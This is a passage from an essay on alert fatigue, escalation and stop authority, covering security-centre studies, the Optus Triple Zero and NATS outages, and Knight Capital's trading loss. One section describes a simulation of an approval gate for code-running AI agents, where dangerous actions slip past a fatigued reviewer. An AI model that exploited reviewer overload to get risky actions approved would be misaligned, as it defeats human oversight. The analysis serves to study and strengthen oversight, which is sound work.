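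For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security operations practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts. The researchers also interviewed 21 staff at seven security operations centres. One lead analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

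The interviews suggest that most of these alarms were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that had an innocent explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data. The centre felt it could not switch the alarm off.

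Benign triggers may also explain why studies disagree about false positives. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an earlier interview study of security staff, found that analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alerts can truthfully report few false positives and still spend the day on alerts that need no action.

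It is harder to show that the volume of alerts makes people miss attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues point to the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed $1.6m detection system found the malware, and the security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff there may have been sceptical of the alarm. That may well be right, but the Minneapolis team could also have failed to act because it was overloaded or unsure whose job it was.

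Some analysts who monitored networks for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to pass on anything suspicious, because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This suggests that incentives can make reviewers more willing to escalate instead of more dismissive, though in this case the analysts passed the false alarms on to customers.

Analysts did better in a small field test. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts half an hour to judge six cases from their own security operations centre, two of which were genuine threats. The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions (83%) right, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. Eleven analysts recognised that alerts about software developers' traffic were harmless, but only one could say why.

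Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition about what is normal. Such intuition works well on recurring harmless alerts but poorly on attacks that resemble them. On the two genuine threats, the analysts got four of 24 decisions wrong and skipped one. The test is weak evidence about fatigue, however, because it was short and a third of the cases were real threats, so the analysts had good reason to look closely.

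### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each alert uses up some of a reviewer's attention, escalating more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated approval gate for AI agents that write and run code. A guard program gives each action that the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews passes a capacity, C, and then becomes less reliable with each further review:

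r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action and ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 actions, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Raising the share of actions that go to the reviewer reduces the first risk and increases the second, so the safest share lies somewhere in between:

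| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These numbers come from a simulation on 125 actions, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers. Turan was also the only person to label the actions and deliberately included many hard ones, so 83 of the 125 count as dangerous, a far higher share than an ordinary operations team would see. The paper reports only moderate agreement about which actions are risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) among three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, so the figure does not measure how far people would disagree.

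In the model, only the number of reviews tires a reviewer, so hiring more people would help. Five people who reviewed 25 actions each would catch every dangerous one. The harm from escalating everything also depends on the order of the work, because an extra review does harm only if it tires the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could start with the actions that the guard rated riskiest, escalating everything would catch more dangerous actions, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. That is often impossible at an approval gate, where the agent is waiting for each answer. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's observers did after a break.

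### Restoring attention

Mackworth's results on breaks and feedback suggest that companies can keep reviewers attentive by changing the work rather than appealing to them to be careful. In another early experiment, from 1958, Klein and Feltmate report that a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

Breaks reduce capacity, though. The team of six in the queueing example receives 27 cases an hour. If breaks took a tenth of their time, they could handle about 32 cases an hour instead of 36, and the mean wait would rise from just under three minutes to six and a half, by the Erlang C formula. Rotating people through other duties reduces capacity in a similar way unless the company hires more people, so keeping reviewers attentive depends partly on having enough staff.

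Another way to change the work is to give some of it back to people. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of operators' behaviour, treats it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. At the company with the refund software, the employee might handle some refunds from start to finish. This makes the automation less efficient, but the employee keeps practising the judgment needed to check refunds.

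Better alerts address the cause of the base-rate problem. Many security teams use risk-based alerting, which scores alerts by their context. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but together on one machine they suggest an attack. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested five clues on eight sets of alerts: how severe an alert is, how many others occur near it, how varied those nearby alerts are, how rare its type is and how irregularly it recurs. Combining the clues ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone.

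For the 509 alerts, those averages would put about 40 false alerts ahead of a typical real one, compared with 140 under severity ranking and 250 in random order. Reviewers who started at the top would find real cases much more often and have a reason to keep looking. However, Uetz and colleagues measured the ranking but not reviewers' attention, and four of their five environments were testbeds.

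A cruder way to reduce the number of alerts is to suppress the kinds that keep turning out to be harmless. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression among the habits of overloaded analysts that leave blind spots for attackers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that suppressions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. A suppression added for a good reason may still be hiding alerts long after the reason has gone.

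There is less evidence on interface design. Citigroup's list of 711 warnings shows how badly a screen can present information, but not which design would make people notice more. The staff whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed wanted alarms to come with an explanation and context. Supplying more data may not be enough, because the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test complained of missing information when nearly all of it was available in the logs or the centre's equipment database. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a way to show analysts how far to trust an alert, but tests it only in simulation and leaves a study with 40 people for later. This is typical of the field, as Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies they reviewed had evidence from working security centres.

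## Controls ignored or authority unclear: two explanations of late intervention

A reviewer may have time for a case, notice a problem, and still not act. Inquiries often conclude that the company had suitable controls and its staff ignored them. If so, the company needs more discipline and closer checks that staff follow procedure. A rival explanation is that nobody clearly had the power to act. People may have waited for someone senior, assumed that another team owned the problem, or followed a protocol that did not let them skip steps. Stricter discipline would not help them and could slow them down further. They lack the recognised power to halt a system without first asking someone else (stop authority), or a similar power to call in whoever can repair it.

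An outage at an Australian phone company best supports the explanation that staff intervene late because controls are ignored, while a failure in British air traffic control best supports the explanation that they do so because authority is unclear. Each case also contains evidence for the other explanation.

### Optus, 18 September 2025

Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, must connect its customers to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number. On 18 September 2025 a routine upgrade blocked most Triple Zero calls from its customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales for almost 14 hours. Of 605 attempted calls, 455 failed. Optus linked two deaths to the outage, and coroners were still investigating a year later, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

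Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced executive. Schott's report, which Optus published in December 2025, lists at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia, the equipment maker that ran Optus's network operations from Chennai, India. TelSoc, Australia's Telecommunications Association, republished a detailed account of the report's findings.

Nokia was upgrading eighteen firewalls and had finished fifteen without trouble. The sixteenth was a type that engineers normally upgrade without isolating it from the network. They had upgraded six others of that type in the same programme, including one on 4 September, without isolating any. This time an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure, checked with a colleague, and on 15 September approved isolating the equipment "to err on the side of caution".

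Isolating equipment is safe only if engineers first divert the traffic that runs through it. Optus asked Nokia to lock the gateway, which would stop it carrying calls, but did not clearly ask for a diversion. On 17 September, Nokia's staff chose a written procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, although a newer one had been in use at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three Nokia colleagues reviewed the choice and missed the omission. Nokia told Optus that it would do the work that night and went ahead without receiving a reply.

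Nokia had also classed the change as urgent and as having "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. The equipment inventory listed the firewall as low risk, so the senior board that examines risky changes did not see this one either.

When Nokia locked the gateway, ordinary calls dropped briefly and then found another route. Emergency calls work differently, because the phone has to register afresh for each one, and most phones failed to find another way through. Nobody at either company understood this until the following afternoon:

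| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia locks the gateway |
| Minutes later | An alert fires, and Nokia's staff put it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour after that | A second alert fires. Optus opens an incident and asks Nokia whether the upgrade is the cause, but nobody investigates |
| After the change | Routine checks show call failures rising, and the engineers miss it |
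| 10:13 to 14:11 | Five customers tell Optus that they cannot reach 000. The call centre escalates none of the reports |
| 13:31 | South Australia's ambulance service notifies Optus, which makes test calls |
| 13:51 | Optus declares a major incident |
| 14:20 | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that Optus fixed the fault within minutes of becoming aware of it. The repair itself did take only minutes, but 49 minutes passed between the ambulance service's message and the instruction to unlock. At the day's average rate, about 27 more emergency calls would have failed in that time.

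Two days after the outage, the chief executive, Stephen Rue, told reporters that there had been no alarms to show that emergency calls were failing, as iTnews reported in *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Schott's account of the two alerts contradicts this. Rue later told a Senate committee that engineers had "misinterpreted" alerts, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

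### Did the staff ignore the controls?

Schott blames the outage on a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". On this account, the controls existed, but people skipped them or carried them out carelessly. Optus's chairman, John Arthur, accepted the criticism before the Senate committee in February 2026, saying, "Although we had controls and processes in place, they weren't followed" (TelSoc, 2026).

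Much of the evidence supports the explanation that controls were ignored. The Optus outage happened only because a series of checks failed, and almost any one of them could have prevented or shortened it. The newer procedure was available, and Optus could have answered Nokia's message. The second alert is the strongest evidence, because someone at Optus opened an incident and rightly asked about the upgrade. Following this up with a test emergency call could have revealed the fault about thirteen hours sooner. Lack of power to act does not explain the delay well, since Optus owned the network and reversed the change within minutes of deciding to.

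Schott also found that internal audits had already identified many of the issues, but that the audit team lacked the standing to make anyone act on its recommendations. Citigroup's auditors had warned about unchecked overrides almost two years before the bank's $1.4bn error. Managers at both companies had been warned in writing that a control was weak, which makes it harder to attribute either failure to a single night's mistakes.

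Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, disputes Schott's reading in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. Hochstein points out that the engineer who locked the gateway carried out the procedure that Nokia had selected and three colleagues had reviewed. Schott nevertheless lists locking the gateway as one of the ten mistakes. Hochstein argues that none of the ten was a failure to follow a process.

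The larger complaint is that Schott does not ask why the choices made sense to the people who made them. Whoever classed the job as "no impact" presumably had a reason. The engineers who checked call failures after the change may have had a dashboard that made the rise hard to see. Schott writes that Nokia's reasons for choosing the 2022 procedure are unclear, and Hochstein thinks an investigation should have found them out. Alerts during maintenance are also often ambiguous. Taking equipment out of service commonly sets some off, so an engineer who sees one during an upgrade can reasonably attribute it to the work.

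Hochstein is right about the engineer who carried out the instructions but overstates the case for everyone else. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* quotes Optus's submission to the Senate, in which Optus calls the 2022 document "outdated" and says the correct process is to redirect the traffic before applying the lock. If a correct process existed, whoever picked the old document departed from it, even though the engineer did not. Schott also found that some engineers missed meetings held to assess the work, which is hard to describe as following a process.

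The three peer reviews are harder to interpret. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of spotting the omission, all three would miss it only about once in 37 times, so the misses were probably not independent. The reviewers may all have only glanced at the document, as Schott's account implies. They may also have trusted it because it was an established procedure, or have known that upgrades of this type did not normally need a diversion. Interviews could have shown which explanation was right. This matters because a warning to take more care would not help reviewers who had checked carefully but with the wrong expectation.

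Other parts of the delay do not fit Schott's explanation. The call-centre staff who took the five customers' reports followed their script, which focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger. One of those customers ended up asking for advice on buying a new phone. If the operators were at fault, it was for following a script that made no provision for a caller who had correctly diagnosed a network failure.

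The monitoring was also inadequate even when people used it as intended. Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total, so the regional failure did not stand out. A regional monitor could have caught it quickly. The 605 attempts came at an average of 43 an hour, so even at a quarter of that rate overnight, the first ten would have come within an hour. If one attempt in twenty normally fails, the chance of seven or more of those ten failing by coincidence is about one in twelve million.

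TelSoc reports that Optus now makes about 2,000 test calls to 000 a day, spread across regions, and is moving its network operations from Chennai to Australia. Optus has also cut the time it needs to identify people whose emergency calls failed from about 12 hours to about 90 minutes. Identifying these people is a separate chance to intervene, because someone who could not reach an ambulance may still need one after the network recovers.

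Another outage soon tested the new arrangements. On 11 September 2026, it stopped 46 callers from reaching 000 and lasted about 76 minutes. Optus said its monitoring had identified the problem within minutes, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). Police checked on the callers and found that none needed further help. The response was much faster than the year before, but it is weak evidence that the regional monitoring works, because the fault also cut off ordinary calls for some 190,000 customers and would have been hard to miss. A fault that affected only emergency calls, as the previous year's did, would be a better test.

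The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) has yet to say why people acted late. In July 2026 it took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging that on 1,005 occasions the company failed to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is $250,000 for each contravention. The allegations concern whether the calls got through, so the court could rule against Optus without deciding whether its engineers were careless or badly organised. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* reports that the Senate committee criticised ACMA's slow investigations and weak powers to gather information.

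### Britain's flight-planning failure, 28 August 2023

At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, one of the busiest flying days of the year, the flight-planning system at NATS, which runs air traffic control over Britain, shut itself down. Restoring it took six hours, though nobody accused the company's engineers of ignoring their procedures. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British aviation, appointed an independent panel to review the failure. According to the panel's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the shutdown affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost airlines, travellers and others between £75m and £100m.

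The fault began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The system had to find the part of the route inside British airspace. When it searched for the exit point, it matched the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The original plan contained only the American one, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave Britain well before it arrived. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself to prevent false information from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

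Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a busy period. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, which grew less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and speeds. NATS told the panel that manual updating could keep up for roughly two hours, after which it would have to restrict flights however much data it had stored. Its engineers therefore had about two hours to intervene before restrictions became necessary. On the day, restrictions took effect at 11:00, nearly two and a half hours after the failure.

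NATS had four levels of engineering support, and each was meant to handle what the one below could not:

| Level | Who they are | When they became involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers on site, each covering 50 to 60 systems | At once |
| 2 | System experts, each covering about five systems, on call at home that day | Reached after 34 minutes, on site after 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 3 | Design experts, not on any rota | Not sought for more than 3 hours |
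| 4 | The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft | Not sought for more than 4 hours |

The Level 2 engineer first tried to repair the system remotely. When that failed, the next step was a full restart, which had to be done on site, and the engineer needed an hour and a half to get there. The engineer's password then proved difficult to verify. The Level 3 engineer did not recognise the error message in the log and needed the manufacturer to interpret it.

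Restarting could not have fixed the fault, because the flight plan that triggered it was still at the front of a queue in the system that passed messages along. That system removed a plan only after receiving confirmation that it had been processed. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan went through and the software shut down again. The engineers had set up a separate queue to hold back new plans, but this plan was not in it.

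Frequentis Comsoft's engineers understood how the two systems worked together and saw that somebody had to move the plan into the holding queue. The company estimates that they found this solution within 30 minutes of NATS contacting them. NATS had the automatic system fully working again at 14:32 and lifted the last flight restrictions at 18:03.

### A protocol that was too slow

The CAA's panel found that the engineers "followed escalation protocols" and lists this among the reasons the repair took so long. NATS, in its own investigation, counts the same behaviour among the day's positive outcomes, but also finds that earlier contact with the manufacturer would most likely have sped up the repair. Both judgments can be right, because the staff followed the company's procedure, which could not be completed in time.

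The protocol was slow because each level tried its own remedies before passing the problem on. This makes sense for most faults. Generalists deal with the easy ones, and the few experts are free for the hard ones. For a fault that only the last level can repair, though, all the time spent at the earlier levels is delay. A company can work out when it has to stop trying:

latest time to escalate = intervention window − time the last level needs

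NATS called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure and restored the system after six, so the last stage, including testing, took a little under two hours. Restrictions began about two and a half hours after the failure. To avoid them at that pace, NATS would have had to call the manufacturer within roughly the first half hour, before anyone had reached the Level 2 engineer. Staff following the four-level protocol could not have done that, however diligent they were.

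A later call to the manufacturer could still have prevented much of the disruption, because the restrictions tightened as the day went on. NATS first allowed 360 flights an hour, then cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. Judging by the journey time, the Level 2 engineer seems to have run out of remote options at about 10:15. If someone had phoned the manufacturer then, and the remaining steps had taken as long as they did, the system would have been working again at about 12:15, minutes before the limit fell to 60.

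This estimate may be too hopeful. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that it could rule out several causes quickly because of the work NATS's engineers had already done. An early call would have come before most of that work, and briefing a supplier also takes people away from the repair. But the engineers could have continued their own attempts while the supplier investigated, and that alone would have shortened the wait.

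It is less clear whether anyone at NATS had the authority to make the call early. The company managed incidents by joint decision, and the panel found that "no single post-holder" was accountable for managing the whole incident. Each engineer could be fully occupied with part of the repair while nobody was responsible for asking whether the protocol was still the right plan. NATS's own investigators concluded that adding one person with oversight of the whole incident could have led to quicker escalation.

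A competing explanation is that the engineers did not know enough. NATS lacked clear documentation of how its systems connected, and Frequentis Comsoft did not think it reasonable to expect NATS's engineers to find the cause without help. An incident manager would not have known the cause either, but did not need to know it to justify calling the manufacturer. By mid-morning it was plain that remote repairs had failed, that the engineer was 90 minutes away and that flight restrictions were close. NATS needed the manufacturer because its engineers lacked knowledge, but unclear authority helps to explain why it waited so long to ask.

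The panel also asked what it would cost to keep Level 2 engineers on site at all times at both of NATS's control centres. NATS estimated that this would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5m and £16.9m a year. Over the five years that the system had been in use, it would have cost between £57m and £85m, not far below the cost of the failure. An engineer on site would have saved about two hours, made up of 34 minutes of trying to make contact and 90 minutes of travel. Phoning the manufacturer once the remote repairs had failed would have saved about as much time without extra engineers.

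That comparison slightly understates the value of on-site experts, who would help with other faults too. The panel decided that permanent cover might not be justified on grounds of safety or cost, but recommended that NATS reconsider its rotas and provide more cover in busy periods such as the summer. NATS had set its rotas by the amount of planned maintenance, so its system experts stayed at home on public holidays, when it did little maintenance, even when air traffic was heavy.

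NATS corrected the software on the night of 18 September 2023, three weeks after the failure. To improve the response to future incidents, its investigators recommended that the escalation process state when to contact a supplier, by elapsed time or another criterion, and that engineers have one document listing suppliers' 24-hour contacts. They also recommended a review of the command structure that would consider appointing a single incident manager. The time limit is the most useful of these recommendations because, with a rule such as "call the manufacturer after 30 minutes", an engineer does not have to admit failure or ask a superior for permission.

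### Authority at Optus and Citigroup

Some of the delay at Optus also looks like a problem of authority. Schott found that the networks division should have handed control to the company's central crisis managers on the evening of the outage, when the scale of the failure became clear. Separate divisions slowed the escalation, and one crisis manual was more than 40 pages long, which Schott thought nobody would read in an emergency. Schott recommended relying on a small, trained team that can adapt to events. Hochstein dislikes most of the report but praises this part.

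Nokia was also in an awkward position, because its staff in Chennai worked under a contract that Schott describes as transactional and had a written request from the customer to lock the gateway. Schott noted that morale in the offshore operation appeared poor and suggested that this may discourage staff from challenging errors. An engineer there who suspected the lock was causing trouble would have had to question the customer's instruction in the middle of the night. This is only a plausible obstacle, because nobody has shown that an engineer suspected the lock and kept quiet.

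Optus's silence before the work began is easier to interpret. Nokia announced its plan, heard nothing and carried on, so the silence worked as approval. Besanson's rule for AI agents, which refuses an action when nobody responds in time, would have stopped the work until somebody at Optus had looked at it. That would have postponed the upgrade, but little suggests it was urgent, since Schott found Nokia's "urgent" label unjustified.

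In May 2021, a year before the $1.4bn error, a software fault at Citigroup sent orders out of control at about 600 a second. Each minute that support staff spent getting a trading desk's approval to intervene let through about 36,000 more. The regulators do not say how long the staff waited for approval, and cancelling by hand also took time. But when errors accumulate that quickly, a company has good reason to let the people nearest the system stop it first and explain afterwards.

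Giving staff the authority to stop a system also carries risks. A support engineer who cancels a legitimate order may lose a client money, and one who takes a healthy network out of service may cause the next outage. Companies can limit these risks by granting this authority only for actions that are easy to reverse. Unlocking the gateway at Optus would have qualified, because it only returned the equipment to its state the day before.

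### Cases that move from team to team

When nobody is sure who owns a problem, the case can also pass between teams. Each wrong team opens it, spends time on it, decides that the fault lies elsewhere and sends it to the back of another queue. In the earlier duplicate-payments example, one wrong team would add about 22 minutes of routing, acknowledgement and diagnosis, so the response would finish 55 minutes after the fault began instead of 33, with a window of 30. If each transfer had a 60% chance of reaching the right team, a case would visit 0.67 wrong teams on average, which would add about 15 minutes, though some cases would be delayed much longer.

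This problem is acute at large cloud-computing companies, where the servers, the storage or the network might have caused a customer's application to break, and each has its own team. In *Scouts*, Jiaqi Gao, Nofel Yaseen and colleagues (2020) studied incidents at Microsoft and reported that sending one to the wrong team can make diagnosis take ten times as long. Some of that difference is probably due to the incidents themselves, since obscure faults are harder to route and to diagnose. The researchers proposed giving each team a program that predicts whether the team is responsible for an incident. The physical network team's program alone would have sped up the response to 65% of the misrouted incidents in their data.

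Better routing helps when a team owns the fault. But the NATS failure arose between two systems that the company's engineers understood well separately. After the second alert at Optus, the company asked Nokia whether the upgrade was the cause, and each could then reasonably have thought that the other was investigating. In such cases, someone has to stay responsible for the problem as it passes between teams or companies. The CAA's panel found that nobody at NATS had that job.

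### Who gets the blame

The choice between the two explanations also affects who is punished for the failure. On the day Optus released Schott's report, its chairman promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases" for staff the company held accountable, Information Age reported.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish argues that the blamed operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts heavily emphasised the operators' errors.

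The engineer who locked the Optus gateway fits the description fairly well. The engineer carried out another company's request, using a document that colleagues had chosen and reviewed, on equipment that handled emergency calls in a way that surprised the industry. The people who chose the document or dismissed the alerts had more control, so the argument is a weaker defence of them. Blame at Optus also extended beyond the operators. Schott criticised the company's weak risk function, and the Senate committee criticised both the company's management culture and the regulator.

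Blame can also affect how much an investigation learns, because an engineer who expects dismissal has a reason to say as little as possible. NATS told the people it interviewed that it was examining the incident and not them as individuals, and its lead investigator thanked them for their openness. Its report explains fairly precisely what the engineers tried and why it failed, whereas Schott's does not explain why Nokia's staff chose the old procedure. Two reports are not enough to show that the difference in approach caused the difference in detail, especially as NATS was investigating its own staff and Schott had to deal with two companies.

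Excusing everyone would be a mistake, though. If a company finds that people knew a check was compulsory, had time to do it and signed it off without doing it, it has good reason to hold them to account. It is hard to establish those facts before deciding on the punishment.

### Telling the explanations apart

A useful start is to divide the delay at the point where somebody recognised that there was a problem:

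| Incident | Before anyone recognised the problem | From recognition to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, May 2022 | About 10 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
| NATS, August 2023 | Almost none | 6 hours |
| Optus, September 2025 | More than 13 hours | About 50 minutes |

Unclear authority over the repair can explain only the delay after staff recognised the problem, because people do not wait for permission to fix a problem they have not seen. It could therefore account for much of the delay at NATS, but for less than an hour of it at Optus. Most of Optus's delay came from missed signals, which were more likely caused by ignored controls, poor monitoring and inattention. However, unclear authority may also have contributed to the delay before recognition, if doubt about who owned the second alert kept staff from recognising the fault.

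If the written procedure required a step at the moment of the error and the person left it out, the case for ignored controls is strong. If the person followed the procedure, as the Level 2 engineer at NATS and the call-centre staff at Optus did, the company needs a different procedure.

Records of ordinary days are at least as informative as records of the day of the failure. Ignoring two alerts on 18 September was a lapse by particular people if engineers at Nokia had usually investigated alerts during upgrades. But if they had already dismissed hundreds of such alerts with their managers' knowledge, the written control had stopped operating long before the outage. Citigroup's trader, who clicked through a pop-up that often contained spurious warnings, seems closer to the second case. Investigators could settle the question for Optus by counting the alerts during the fifteen successful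 upgrades and checking what staff did about each one.

To find out whether authority was unclear, investigators can ask each person on shift separately who could have stopped the system or called the manufacturer without permission. If they give different names, authority was unclear, whatever the organisation chart shows. Investigators can also find out what happened to the last person who stopped the system needlessly. Staff who saw a colleague punished for this will probably ask permission next time, even if the manual doesn't require it.

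## The case for stopping systems automatically

Giving staff clear authority to stop a system saves only the time they would have spent asking for permission. They still have to see an alert, work out what it means and act. At Citigroup, share prices started to fall about 80 seconds after the mistaken selling began, and even a well-staffed and confident team could take longer than that to respond. The alternative is to let software stop itself when it crosses a limit and have people decide whether to restart it.

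Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial control rooms, that failures that develop within a few seconds need an automatic response, whatever the investment. She added that if engineers can't automate the response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

Automatic limits also help even when there is more time to respond. People who find a system misbehaving usually want to know why before they touch it, and diagnosis can take up most of the response. Software can enforce a limit on a firm's exposure (the amount it has at risk) without a diagnosis, because it only has to measure the exposure.

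### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its $460m loss began with disused code, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until each customer's order was filled. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was full, and did not retest the function. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without end if anything activated it.

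In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it could do any harm.

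When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5bn of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15bn of others it did not own.

Senior staff saw the problem when the market opened and large positions began building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to orders. The account had a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

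The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Removing the code was a natural step because undoing the latest change often fixes a new fault, as it did at Optus. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for such an incident and had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

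### What a limit would have saved

Knight built up $6.65bn of unwanted positions, an average of about $2.5m a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2m limit within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of the positions, or $10m for each minute the router ran.

If a hard block had stopped the router at $2m, and Knight had lost the same proportion of that position, the error would have cost about $140,000. A limit of $200m would have taken some 80 seconds to reach and cost about $14m. A person who disconnected SMARS after five minutes would have kept the loss to around $50m. These figures assume a steady pace, but the failed repair probably made the later minutes worse than the early ones, so the savings may have been larger.

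Knight's loss therefore supports automatic stops less clearly than it first appears. Forty-five minutes is plenty of time for a person to disconnect a router, and a standing instruction to disconnect first and diagnose later would have prevented most of the loss. The automatic limit would have saved most of the remaining $50m, without anyone having to cut off customers' orders at the busiest time of the day.

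Knight already used this kind of stop in one trading group, where it automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, after a desk lost nearly $7.5m by trading on leftover test data, Knight changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after a trade. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing each fault without considering whether its other systems needed similar protection.

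### Limits, kill functions and market halts

The SEC's market access rule was already in force. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders outside set price or size limits, and apparent duplicates. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the review mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

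The European Commission's 2017 regulation requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle, which disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person switches it back on. Power Peg's fault was repetition, so a throttle would have suited it well.

Under the chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, firms must also have a kill function that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. They must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk.

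A kill function can depend on a person deciding to use it, in which case it shortens only the last step of the response. It also can't reverse completed trades. At Knight, cancelling the outstanding orders would have achieved little unless somebody also disconnected the router, because it would have kept sending new ones.

Exchanges have their own automatic halts, which apply whoever caused the problem. In the United States, if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close, share trading pauses across the market for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. Market-wide halts protect other investors from a panic, but they come late for the firm at fault because prices have to move first. A serious error can also fail to trigger them. On the morning of Citigroup's mistake, the STOXX 600 fell by just over two percentage points, far less than the 7%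 fall required for a halt in the United States.

Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls by ESMA and national regulators as a follow-up to that crash. In February, ESMA (2026) published a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading that covers areas where national supervisors had diverged, including pre-trade controls. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Neither the American nor the European rule sets the numerical threshold at which a firm's systems should stop.

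### Choosing where to stop

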